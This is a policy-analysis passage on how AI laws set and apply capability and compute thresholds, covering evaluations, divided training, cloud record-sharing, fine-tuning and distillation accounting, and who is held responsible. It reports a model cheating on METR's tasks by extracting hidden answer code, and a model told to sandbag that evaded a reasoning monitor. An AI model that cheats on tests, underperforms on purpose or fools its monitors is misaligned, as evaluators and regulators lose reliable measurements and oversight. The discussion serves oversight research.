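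There is a practical case for leaving at least the choice of tests to people who can change them quickly. OpenAI retired the two cyber tests it had used to identify High models because its newer models scored too well on them for the results to be informative. A statute that named either test would already need amending. Legislators could avoid that by defining the dangerous ability in law and letting an agency choose and replace the tests.

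### One model, three measurements

Even when a capability threshold is fixed, the result depends on who measures the model and how. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running.

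The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
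| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Excluding the runs that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

If a law had set a threshold at 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it on METR's standard method and above it on the other two. The right method depends on the law's purpose. An employer who wants to know how much work the model can do should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about break-ins has some reason to count it as success, because getting round the controls on a test is a relevant skill.

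METR still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had placed the model below even the High level. METR's conclusion may be sound, but it came from expert judgement, which a threshold written as a number of hours would not have allowed.

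Refusals cause a similar problem. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, with 80 per cent as the indicative threshold for High. Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, but it refused many questions because of its safety training. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90 per cent. Across the four tests for this level, Astra passed two thresholds on its raw scores and three after the adjustment. OpenAI treated Astra as High. This is the cautious reading, because a user who got past the refusals might get the answers.

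A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that such findings come mostly from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade its monitors. The results do not show that Astra hid its abilities during the tests for its own rating, but the company says it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to hide its abilities.

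OpenAI has since proposed a common metric for developers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. The main metric would be perplexity, another way of expressing a model's loss when it predicts text, and other evaluations would supplement it.

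Perplexity is easier to measure than the ability to attack a browser, and requires less judgement. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity is also limited as a threshold because it describes a single model, not a product built from several.

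### Which system the test covers

Most capability thresholds apply to individual models. But a combination of models can do things that none of them can do alone, so rating each model does not show what a product built from them can do. Ansari notes that a model with modest ability on its own can also become a powerful agent when other software gives it tools, lasting memory and access to outside resources.

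Test scores also rise with the inference compute discussed earlier. On a benchmark that asks models to turn known flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when the two produced similar amounts of text. But the older model reached a higher maximum score, 30 per cent compared with 22 per cent, by producing far more text. OpenAI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on what its models can do.

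OpenAI's browser test evaluated a system, because it included subagents and web access. The company did less testing when it turned Astra into a product. In late September it launched "dots", agents that run continuously, have their own cloud computer and delegate work to subagents. It tested how well dots resisted manipulation and stayed within their instructions, but it carried over Astra's cyber and biology ratings without reporting new capability tests. This makes little difference in cybersecurity, where Astra is at the top level. In biology there is still a higher level, and a product that works for longer with more tools might come closer to it than the model did alone.

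Suppose a software company licenses a model that its developer rated High in cybersecurity. The company adds specialised code-analysis tools and lets the model work for days, a setup the developer never tested. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, adding a feature to a frontier model can be a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report. But that duty falls on the model's frontier developer, which may not know what its customer has added, and not on the software company, which has trained no model.

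Some additions do not change a model's behaviour much. OpenAI ran Astra in both dots and Codex, its coding product, and its safeguards blocked 92 per cent of requests for exploit development and simulated attacks in each. However, OpenAI made both products as well as the model, and had adapted its protections to each product. An outside deployer might not be able to do the same.

Suppose a product calls models from two companies, and each model is below the Critical level on its own developer's scale. The two scales may use different tests and definitions, so nobody can add the ratings together the way a regulator can add up two training runs. Each developer can test its own model, but only the maker of the product can readily test the two models together.

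Monitoring has the same gap. OpenAI recognises in its analysis of cyber threats that a user can combine individually permissible steps across accounts and products into something harmful. The company can look for such patterns among its own customers, but it cannot see what the same person asks a competitor's model to do.

The federal bill only partly covers this case. It excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm. If both models contributed, both developers could be responsible for assessing the risk. But the bill counts only foreseeable risks, and neither developer can easily foresee what the other's model will add.

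A model used only inside its developer can still do damage, as the Hugging Face breach showed. The developer may also run more copies of it than any customer could, with better tools and fewer refusals. The July text would require a public report on a model only when the developer makes the model available to others. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Frontier developers below the large tier would not have to send this summary, but they would still have to report serious incidents. Ansari cites Pistillo's finding that the EU's AI Act applies to internal use with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties would operate there.

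For now, the main controls on internal use are the developer's own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI now keeps models off the live internet during frontier training. The company says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee, which leaves some discretion over when a second opinion is needed.

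### Testing the whole system

The direct remedy is to test a product in the form people will use. In OpenAI's work on dots, when the company put other tasks between the first and the last, moderate breaches of the agent's instructions appeared in 8.6 per cent of trials with five intervening tasks and 19.7 per cent with ten. A test of single requests would have missed this. But testing every product this way would be difficult, because a popular model may have thousands of deployers, each with different tools, and the browser attack alone took 41 hours under expert supervision. Compute can serve as a first filter for which models to test, but it does not identify the dangerous combinations. A developer could instead test the strongest system it can build and apply that rating to anything weaker, though the rating would not cover a stronger system built by a customer.

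Tests also go out of date when the product changes. The federal bill would require a new report after a substantial modification, and would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for what counts as one. Until a regulator sets clear criteria, developers have to decide which changes are significant. They could also make ten small changes, none significant alone, and end up with a very different product. The definition in the July text refers to a single significant change, so the criteria would need a rule that counts small changes together by comparing the current system with the last one tested.

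Outside evaluators can reduce the developer's control over the result if they have enough access and independence. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and to a version with fewer safeguards, but its confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says the review, which it understood to cover only confidential information, did not change its conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information. Evaluators can also be short of time. The UK's AI Security Institute had only a limited period with Astra and did not complete its tests of how well people could monitor the model when it acts as an agent.

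The licensed reviewers in the federal bill would have a stronger position. They would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to disclose any material limits on their access. But the bill would give them access to very large frontier developers, which usually would not include a company that combines other people's models.

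That leaves duties on deployers, who know which models and tools their products contain. A general duty to test would also cover every small business that connects a chatbot to its calendar, so the duty would need its own threshold, perhaps based on what the combined system can do or how long it can act without supervision. Ansari reports that Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before regulating the companies that build on their models. That would spare small deployers, but in the two-company case the only party able to test the whole product would have no obligation to do so.

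## Dividing the training, and building on another developer's model

Training a model can take more computation than any one party reports. A developer may divide the training among several data centres, cloud accounts or companies, or build on a model that someone else has trained.

The European and Californian thresholds apply to a model wherever its training takes place, so a developer cannot lower the total that the law counts by spreading its training run over ten sites. If it fails to report a total above the threshold, it has broken the law, and the regulator's difficulty is detecting this. A company that builds on another developer's model can report every figure truthfully and still have no obligations under the threshold, because the law might not add the two companies' computation together.

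### Training at several sites

Most training at several sites has nothing to do with avoiding regulation. Kryś, Sharma and Egan note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that the largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 homes use, and that demand could reach 5 gigawatts by 2030. Few places can supply that much power. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. A regulator therefore can't treat a second site as a sign of evasion.

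In these cases one company coordinates the training, an arrangement Kryś and colleagues call "distributed". They reserve "decentralised" for projects in which many people contribute chips over the internet and nobody is in charge. By mid-2025 start-ups had raised about $145 million for decentralised training and had produced models with about 10 billion parameters, which did worse on benchmarks than ordinary models of similar size. These projects are far below the legal thresholds, but if they grew they would be hard to regulate, because the European Commission expects the provider of a consortium's model usually to be its coordinator, and a fully decentralised project has none.

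Newer training methods have made both kinds easier because the sites need to exchange far less data, about 500 times less in some experiments. Kryś and colleagues conclude that developers could now avoid oversight much more easily by splitting a run among cloud companies, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try. They add that the new methods don't reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so the companies with the most chips keep their lead and export controls on chips still matter.

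*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulator to test whether a rich developer could exceed the legal thresholds using only sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. Rahman, who built the simulator, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In the simulation, the developer could exceed the thresholds, but reaching 10^25 operations this way cost about three times as much as at a single site. The hardware would cost about $31 million for the European threshold and $3.8 billion for the Californian one, and Rahman expects such extra costs to deter developers for now.

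The developer would also get a worse model for its money. By Rahman's adjustment for quality, the $3.8 billion run would produce a model about as good as one trained conventionally with 2 × 10^25 operations. Rahman thinks the adjustment is too harsh in milder cases, but this case is severe.

Nobody has trained a model this way at close to the scale in question. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the European threshold and a two-hundredth of the Californian one. The simulator's main estimates of efficiency come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training in parallel, and Rahman extends them to up to 250 times as many. The simulator also assumes the developer has enough fresh training data and can keep the operation going for up to two years. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust and the exact figures above 10^26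 very uncertain, which seems about right.

### Customer checks and shared records

Developers who rent their chips leave records with a cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies should have duties like those of banks and airlines, which already verify identities, keep records and sometimes refuse a customer. Heim and colleagues think a cloud company's billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to tell a large training run from other work. Checking what data the customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test would require access to the customer's code and data.

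Executive Order 14110 required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to domestic customers, but the order ended in January 2025.

Each cloud company sees only its own part of a divided training run, so *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to add the parts together. Each company would record the size and duration of its customers' large jobs and mark those that could be training. It would then send the records, identified by customer number instead of name, to a central body or to the other cloud companies. Whoever held the combined records would total each customer's possible training jobs, across companies and over time, and select the customer for inspection if the total passed a threshold. This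 is an aggregation rule applied by software, much like the requirement that banks add up a customer's cash deposits.

Seferis and Fist accept that the system would produce false alarms, because they consider an unnecessary inspection less serious than a missed training run. The system also doesn't have to make evasion impossible, because an evader forced to spend three years or more on a run that normally takes about 100 days would end up with an out-of-date model.

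Seferis and Fist concluded that detection is probably feasible by reasoning through possible cases, not by running a trial with real customers. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs, which is plausible because the equipment is so expensive. They also assume that these companies will share their records, which the companies did only in part when Seferis and Fist wrote. The main obstacle is political, since the United States, the EU and China would all have to take part. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues thought that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to keep up with the new training methods.

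If a sharing rule only required cloud companies to report jobs above some minimum size, that minimum would need to be far below the threshold for a whole model, or the parts of a divided training run would never be counted toward the total. The rule would also need to define a customer, because two companies under one owner can hold separate accounts. Most of the largest cloud companies either develop AI themselves or have close partnerships with companies that do, so sending records to a central body, rather than directly to each other, would keep them from learning what their rivals were training.

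Heim and colleagues would also apply the duties to companies that train in their own data centres, so that no company could avoid them by calling its computing use internal. This would close a large gap in the rules, but each company would be keeping records on itself, and a regulator would want an independent way to check them.

### Registering clusters and tracking chips

One independent check is a register of large clusters, which are groups of chips connected to work on the same job. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters that had fast internal connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. Running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster a third as fast would take about three months, an ordinary length for a training run, and did not have to be reported. The order also required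 companies to report the training run itself, but if a company using the smaller cluster failed to do so, the register would not have helped officials find it.

Rahman examines a proposal by Scher and colleagues (2025) for an international agreement that would require owners to register clusters equivalent to 16 or more Nvidia H100 chips. A 16-chip cluster would need about 500 years to reach 10^26 operations at the same 40 per cent utilisation, so an evader would have to run a great many of them. But this low threshold would also apply to far more owners, and it is part of a plan to ban training above 10^24 operations, which no government has come close to adopting.

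Rahman would add a second metric to the register, the amount of fast memory attached to the chips, because clusters with the same speed can hold models of very different sizes. Owners would have to register any cluster that passed either limit. Rahman estimates that the change would raise the cost of secretly reaching 10^25 operations by about half, and that a model of the same quality would need about five times as many sites. The usual research workstation, with four to eight chips, would remain exempt.

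A register of individual chips would record who owns each one and when it is sold or scrapped. It would work especially well against divided training, which is less efficient than training at one site and so needs more chips. Future chips could also help to confirm their location by measuring how long a signal takes to reach a known server, or could stop working unless the owner renewed a licence. Most chips already in use can't do either, and engineers can't add these features to many of them, so the gap will last as long as those chips remain in use.

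Rahman's other main remedy is to pay and protect whistleblowers. An operation with hundreds of sites needs many people to install and repair the equipment, and any of them might report it. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, already pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their tips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would create a similar scheme for violations of chip export rules, and Rahman wants one for unauthorised training too. Such a scheme could start at once because it requires no new hardware, but it would do little against a foreign government, whose employees are beyond the reach of American rewards and protection.

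Large purchases of chips also show up in company accounts, where auditors can find them. Inspectors who visit one suspicious site may find evidence of the others, and Rahman cites the nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia as a model. Rahman rejects monitoring internet traffic as ineffective. Seferis and Fist are more hopeful about traffic as a clue, but they are considering very large jobs inside a few cloud companies, while Rahman is considering small private sites. Both could be right, because cloud records are better suited to finding those who rent chips, while registers of chips and clusters are better suited to finding those who own them.

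### How much of an earlier model to count

None of these measures helps if the law does not treat the parts as one model. This problem arises when a developer builds on an existing model. The developer can fine-tune the model, distil it into a new one, or add parameters to it and train the larger version, which learns faster because part of it has already been trained. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a way to count each of these methods towards a compute threshold.

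They would count the computation added by fine-tuning only if it exceeded 15 per cent of the original amount, whether in one round or several, so that routine adjustments would be exempt. When they wrote, the website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, too many for any regulator to follow.

The 15 per cent comes from the scaling law in a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as the Chinchilla paper. Pistillo and Villalobos take the loss to fall in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. They estimate that measured loss varies by about 1 per cent from chance alone, so a tester can be reasonably sure that a fall of 2 per cent is real. The increase in compute needed for that is:

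0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15.

The arithmetic is sound, but it gives the smallest improvement that a tester can detect, which isn't necessarily one that matters for safety. A developer can also get a large gain on particular tasks with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance with between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the original compute. They also assumed that fine-tuning usually took less than 1 per cent of the original compute. If training after the main run now takes 10 to 20 per cent of the total, as the industry estimates mentioned earlier suggest, a 15 per cent limit divides ordinary projects more or less arbitrarily.

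The proposal was written for Executive Order 14110, which did not say whether fine-tuning counted. The AI Act and California's SB 53 both count a developer's own fine-tuning and have no 15 per cent exemption, so adopting the proposal in either law would loosen the rules.

For distilled and similarly reused models, Pistillo and Villalobos assume that a developer can use up to about ten times less compute. They suggest that regulators could either lower the threshold tenfold for such models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU, or cover the new model (the "student") whenever the model it learned from (the "teacher") was above the threshold.

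The evidence for the tenfold saving combines different kinds of measurement. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a saving of only two and a half times. A model called MiniMA took 50 times less compute. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but that figure measures size, not compute. Some of the other figures come from reinforcement learning, where reusing earlier agents reduced the compute needed for a new agent by a factor of 10 to 15 if it matched them, but only two to five if it surpassed them. A student model can also match its teacher on the tests in a paper and do worse elsewhere. Tenfold is a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude, but it is too imprecise to use as a conversion rate in a statute.

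A rule that covered students of large teachers would not need a conversion rate. It would also apply to a developer that trained a very large model, kept it for internal use and sold only a small model distilled from it. But the regulator would have to know about the teacher.

European law already deals with part of this case. Recital 111 of the AI Act covers the computation a teacher model uses to write training text for a student, since that text is synthetic data, but it doesn't mention the computation that trained the teacher. The Commission's guidelines go further when one provider develops both models. They list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and they treat any later development by or for the same provider as part of the same model. A provider that distilled its own model would have some trouble arguing that the result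 was a new and much smaller one. The guidelines apply different rules when another company does the work.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expanding a model reduces training compute by between 20 and 76 per cent. They suggest thresholds for expanded models of 5 × 10^25 operations in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, which correspond to a 50 per cent reduction. A more cautious regulator could use 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24.

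More experiments support this range than the tenfold figure, and they at least measure the same thing. But the models were tiny by current standards, mostly versions of BERT and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019 with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. The 76 per cent saving comes from an image-recognition model. The same study found savings of 39 and 60 per cent for its two language models, and other studies found savings as low as 22 per cent. These experiments don't establish how much a developer would save by expanding a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

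Pistillo and Villalobos call for better experiments, but even with these, a regulator would still need to know which techniques a developer had used, and would need a rule for developers who used more than one.

### Two firms and one model

Suppose firm A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and lets others build on it. Firm B, which has no other connection with A, trains it further with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is above California's threshold of 10^26, but each firm used less than that.

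The answer under SB 53 depends on how two definitions combine. In Counsel Stack's copy of the text, a frontier model's computing power includes what was used for "the original training run", for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and for "other material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun training such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the threshold.

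On a broad reading, B is a frontier developer. The counting clause includes the original run, with no condition on who carried it out, and it refers to "a preceding foundation model", not to the developer's own. The total is therefore 1.1 × 10^26, and the finished model is a frontier model. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to the same specification, so B's computing power should include the run that B built on. This reading also fits the law's purpose, since the model's abilities don't depend on how many companies paid for the training.

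On a narrow reading, neither firm is a frontier developer. "The person has used" most naturally means computing power that the person used itself, and B used only 3 × 10^25 operations. A used 8 × 10^25 and never trained a frontier model. The odd result is that California would have a frontier model without a frontier developer. Because SB 53 places its duties on frontier developers, nobody would have to publish a transparency report or report an incident.

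The broad reading also has an odd result. If all the computing power in the original run counts as B's, a student who spends a weekend fine-tuning a model already above 10^26 has trained a frontier model and used enough computing power to be a frontier developer. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended that. The clause applies the word "material" to other modifications, and a court could avoid the result by holding that fine-tuning must be material too, but the definitions don't say how much is material.

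The narrow reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, and it protects small developers. A court might still prefer the broad reading for a company like B, which contributed over a quarter of the total computation. An amendment could settle this by stating how much computation a company must add before the original model's computation counts toward its total.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the new version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* still gave this figure in April 2026.

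A third of A's 8 × 10^25 is about 2.7 × 10^25. B added 3 × 10^25, or 37.5 per cent, so B would normally become a provider. A's model was already at eight times the European threshold, and the Commission presumes that a substantially modified version of such a model also has high-impact capabilities. B would therefore take on the duties for models with systemic risk. Its documentation and copyright duties would cover only its own changes, and A would remain responsible for the original model.

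The Commission justifies the one-third figure by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect the risks. It cites no experiments showing that the risks change at that point, so the figure is a judgement, as the 15 per cent proposal largely is. The Commission admits that few modifications now reach the threshold and says it may change its approach.

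If B cannot find out or estimate how much compute A used, the guidelines use the legal threshold in place of the original amount. For a model with systemic risk, B then becomes a provider at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This is an eighth of the figure based on A's true total, so B has a good reason to ask A for that total.

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines do not specify whether a company's successive modifications count together towards the one-third figure. It adds that the guidelines elsewhere emphasise a model's whole life and the cumulative amount of computation, which suggests that the modifications should be counted together. The problem is harder if different companies make the modifications. If B added 30 per cent and an unrelated firm C later added the same amount, the model would have 60 per cent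 more training than A gave it, but neither B nor C would have passed a third. The Commission could still find that one of them had made a significant change, because the one-third figure is only an indication.

### Derivatives in SB 1047 and distillation in the RAISE Act

California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed amount instead of a share. Anyone who fine-tuned a "covered model" with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Fine-tuning with less computation would have created a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The bill therefore had a category for small changes as well as large ones, unlike SB 53's definitions.

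But these rules applied only if the original model was above 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning a smaller model would probably not have counted. B's 3 × 10^25 operations match the bill's figure, but the rules would not have applied to B because A's model was not covered.

The fixed amount is also stricter than the European share for very large models. If A had used 2 × 10^26 operations, B's 3 × 10^25 would have met SB 1047's threshold, at a cost of about $21 million by Heim and Koessler's price estimate. The European threshold for the same model would be 6.7 × 10^25.

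The table shows how the outcome for B changes with the amount of work each firm does. The last column applies the 15 per cent proposal to a threshold of 10^26.

| Computation by A, then by B | SB 53, broad reading: is B covered? | SB 53, narrow reading: is B covered? | EU one-third guideline: is B a provider? | SB 1047: does B create a covered model? | Pistillo and Villalobos: does B's work count? |
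|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25, then 3 × 10^25 (37.5%) | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| 8 × 10^25, then 2.5 × 10^25 (31%) | Yes | No | Normally not | Probably not | Yes |
| 9 × 10^25, then 1.2 × 10^25 (13%) | Yes | No | Normally not | Probably not | No |
| 2 × 10^26, then 10^24 (0.5%) | Yes, unless the change is too small to be material | No | Normally not | No, a derivative | No |

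In the third row, the finished model's training compute is above 10^26 operations, but only the broad reading of SB 53 makes anyone responsible for the model. The 15 per cent proposal would exclude B's work even though that work takes the model over the threshold. A better version would exempt small additions only if the total stayed below the threshold.

If B had distilled A's model instead of training it further, the more relevant precedent would have been the original version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. It treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7 per cent of the usual threshold. This rule resembles the second remedy that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest for distillation, with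 a minimum cost to spare small projects. It would not have covered B, because it applied only to models distilled from a frontier model, and A's model was too small to be one.

Such a rule also depends on what the student's developer knows. Anyone with access to the teacher can collect its outputs, but the company that trained the teacher may never have published how much compute it used. The Commission's approach to missing figures would help. A statute could presume that the teacher was above the threshold unless the student's developer had reasonable evidence that it was not. Developers who gather training text from the public internet would need separate treatment, since they may be training on the outputs of many models without knowing which ones.

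## Which company the law holds responsible

A threshold creates a duty only if the law specifies who must perform it. That is easy when one company designs, trains and sells a model. When a client orders the model, a subsidiary trains it or a buyer takes it over, an attribution rule is needed to determine who is responsible. Responsibility depends mainly on who trained the model under the American laws, and on who puts it on the market under the EU's AI Act.

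### Developer, provider and affiliate

California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, applies to a "person" who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives uses almost the same words, with "entity" instead of "person". Neither definition requires the developer to release the model, so a company that trains one only for its own use can still be a frontier developer.

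Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. A company that commissions a model and markets it under its own name therefore counts as the provider. The American definitions have no equivalent rule for commissioned work.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the Act does not exempt every model a company keeps in-house, even though a provider has to place the model on the market. This matters for the July break-in at Hugging Face, where an internal research model had the largest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's technical report. Recital 97 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts a company's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and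 do not affect people's rights. The Commission's 2025 guidelines take the same approach. A model that sorts job applications would not be exempt because it affects the applicants. A model that helps engineers build the company's next product is a harder case, since "essential" could mean useful every day or impossible to do without.

SB 53's definition of an affiliate covers control exercised "directly or indirectly". The definition matters only for the revenue test, because the statute has no matching rule that adds up the compute of related companies.

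The July text of the federal bill seems to contain a drafting mistake. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another entity "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, because there is no intermediary. A parent's $6 billion in revenue would count if the parent owned its laboratory through a holding company, but not if it held the shares itself. A court might well reject that reading, but California's wording, "directly or indirectly", would remove the doubt.

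### Who is responsible in four cases

The table shows which company the law most likely holds responsible when the work moves to another company. It covers cases where the finished model is above the compute threshold in each law and the provider offers it in the EU.

| Case | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor trains a model to a client's order | The contractor; the client's position is unclear | As in California | The client, if it markets the model under its own name |
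| A laboratory moves a project to a subsidiary | The subsidiary, with the group's revenue counted | The subsidiary; the group's money may not count if the parent owns it directly | The company that markets the model |
| Independent firms pool their resources | Their joint company, if they form one; otherwise unclear | As in California | Usually the coordinator |
| A developer sells the model and all its rights | The seller; probably not the buyer | As in California | Probably the buyer for its own later sales, but the definition does not mention transfers |

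Suppose a retailer with annual revenue of $2 billion hires a laboratory with annual revenue of $300 million to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. California treats the laboratory as a frontier developer because it trained a frontier model and used the computing power. The laboratory's revenue is too low for the upper tier, and the retailer's revenue doesn't count unless one company controls the other.

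The retailer could also be a frontier developer if it "initiated" the training. That word most naturally covers a developer that has started but not finished a run, but it could also describe a client that ordered the run and chose its size and starting date. The retailer would still need to have "used" the computing power, or intend to. This would be easier to show if the retailer had rented the chips in its own name than if it had paid a fixed price for a finished model.

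If the retailer is a frontier developer, it would be in California's upper tier and would have to publish a safety framework. Under the federal bill, its payments to the laboratory would probably count as AI spending, because the bill includes amounts "paid or incurred" that are attributable to training. But spending, like revenue, matters only if the company is a frontier developer.

Responsibility also depends on when the laboratory hands over the model. SB 53 counts making a model available to a third party as deployment, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If the laboratory delivers a finished model for the retailer to use, it has probably deployed the model and must publish a transparency report, but if it delivers an unfinished model for the retailer to complete, it may not have deployed it. The retailer would then be the company that releases the model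 to the public, and it might not be a frontier developer.

Under California law, if a large laboratory moves a project to a new company that it owns, the subsidiary becomes the frontier developer, and the parent's revenue puts the subsidiary in the upper tier. The parent may keep its own duties if it started the training before the move. In the EU, the move doesn't change the model's compute total, and the threshold for systemic risk doesn't depend on revenue.

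Three unrelated companies, each with $5 billion in annual revenue, could pool their computing by contributing 4 × 10^25 operations each to one model. If they form a joint company to do the training, that company has trained a frontier model and is the frontier developer. But if each firm owns a third of it and none can direct it alone, it may have no affiliates. Its own revenue in the preceding year could be zero, so it would stay out of California's upper tier and would not meet the federal bill's revenue test, although its owners have $15 billion in revenue between them. Merger law has dealt with companies set up for a single deal, and a drafter could likewise count the revenue of every owner with more than a stated share.

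California's law is harder to apply if the three firms work together only by contract, because no single firm has used 10^26 operations and SB 53's definitions do not say whether a group of companies can be a "person". The EU guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider. This gives regulators a starting point, but firms that share decisions equally could still dispute which of them is the provider.

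In California, a person who "has trained" a frontier model is a frontier developer and remains one after selling the model, even without keeping a copy. The sale probably counts as deployment, so the seller would have to publish a transparency report. The buyer has trained nothing and probably has no duties unless it modifies the model. Buying the whole company instead can have much the same commercial result, but the developer then becomes the buyer's subsidiary and the two companies' revenues count together.

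Under the original version of New York's RAISE Act, a buyer that received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model became the large developer and took on its duties, provided the seller kept none of those rights. This rule is better than California's because only the buyer can then change the model or stop using it. But a seller that kept even a small licence would have remained responsible.

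The EU's definition does not quite fit a buyer, because the buyer neither developed the model nor had it developed. But the definition's focus on who markets the model under their own name suggests that the buyer is responsible, and a regulator would have little reason to pursue a seller that had left the business.

### What would prove control

SB 53 does not define "control", although the revenue test depends on it. Its definition of "affiliate" closely follows one in federal securities rules, which define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, by contract or otherwise. A California court could adopt that meaning but would not have to.

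A majority of the votes would normally be enough to show that one company controls another. It is harder to judge a cloud company that owns 40 per cent of a laboratory, supplies all its chips and can veto its budget. The best evidence would be the shareholders' agreement, any right to appoint directors, and records of who decided when to train a model and how large to make it. Dependence alone is weaker evidence, because even a contractor with a single client can refuse the work.

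Control of a company also differs from control of a project. A client can dictate every detail of a training run without having any say in the rest of the contractor's business. An affiliate rule will not cover that client, however broadly a court reads the rule. A rule for commissioned work would have to depend on who specified the model, who paid for it and who received the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Most of this evidence is in private contracts, so a regulator would need the power to demand them.

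### Export controls on rented computing

American export controls already depend on questions of this kind. They are authorisation triggers, because a supplier needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security before sending certain advanced chips to certain customers. The chip rules treat a company as having the nationality of its ultimate parent, so a firm in Singapore with a parent in Beijing counts as Chinese.

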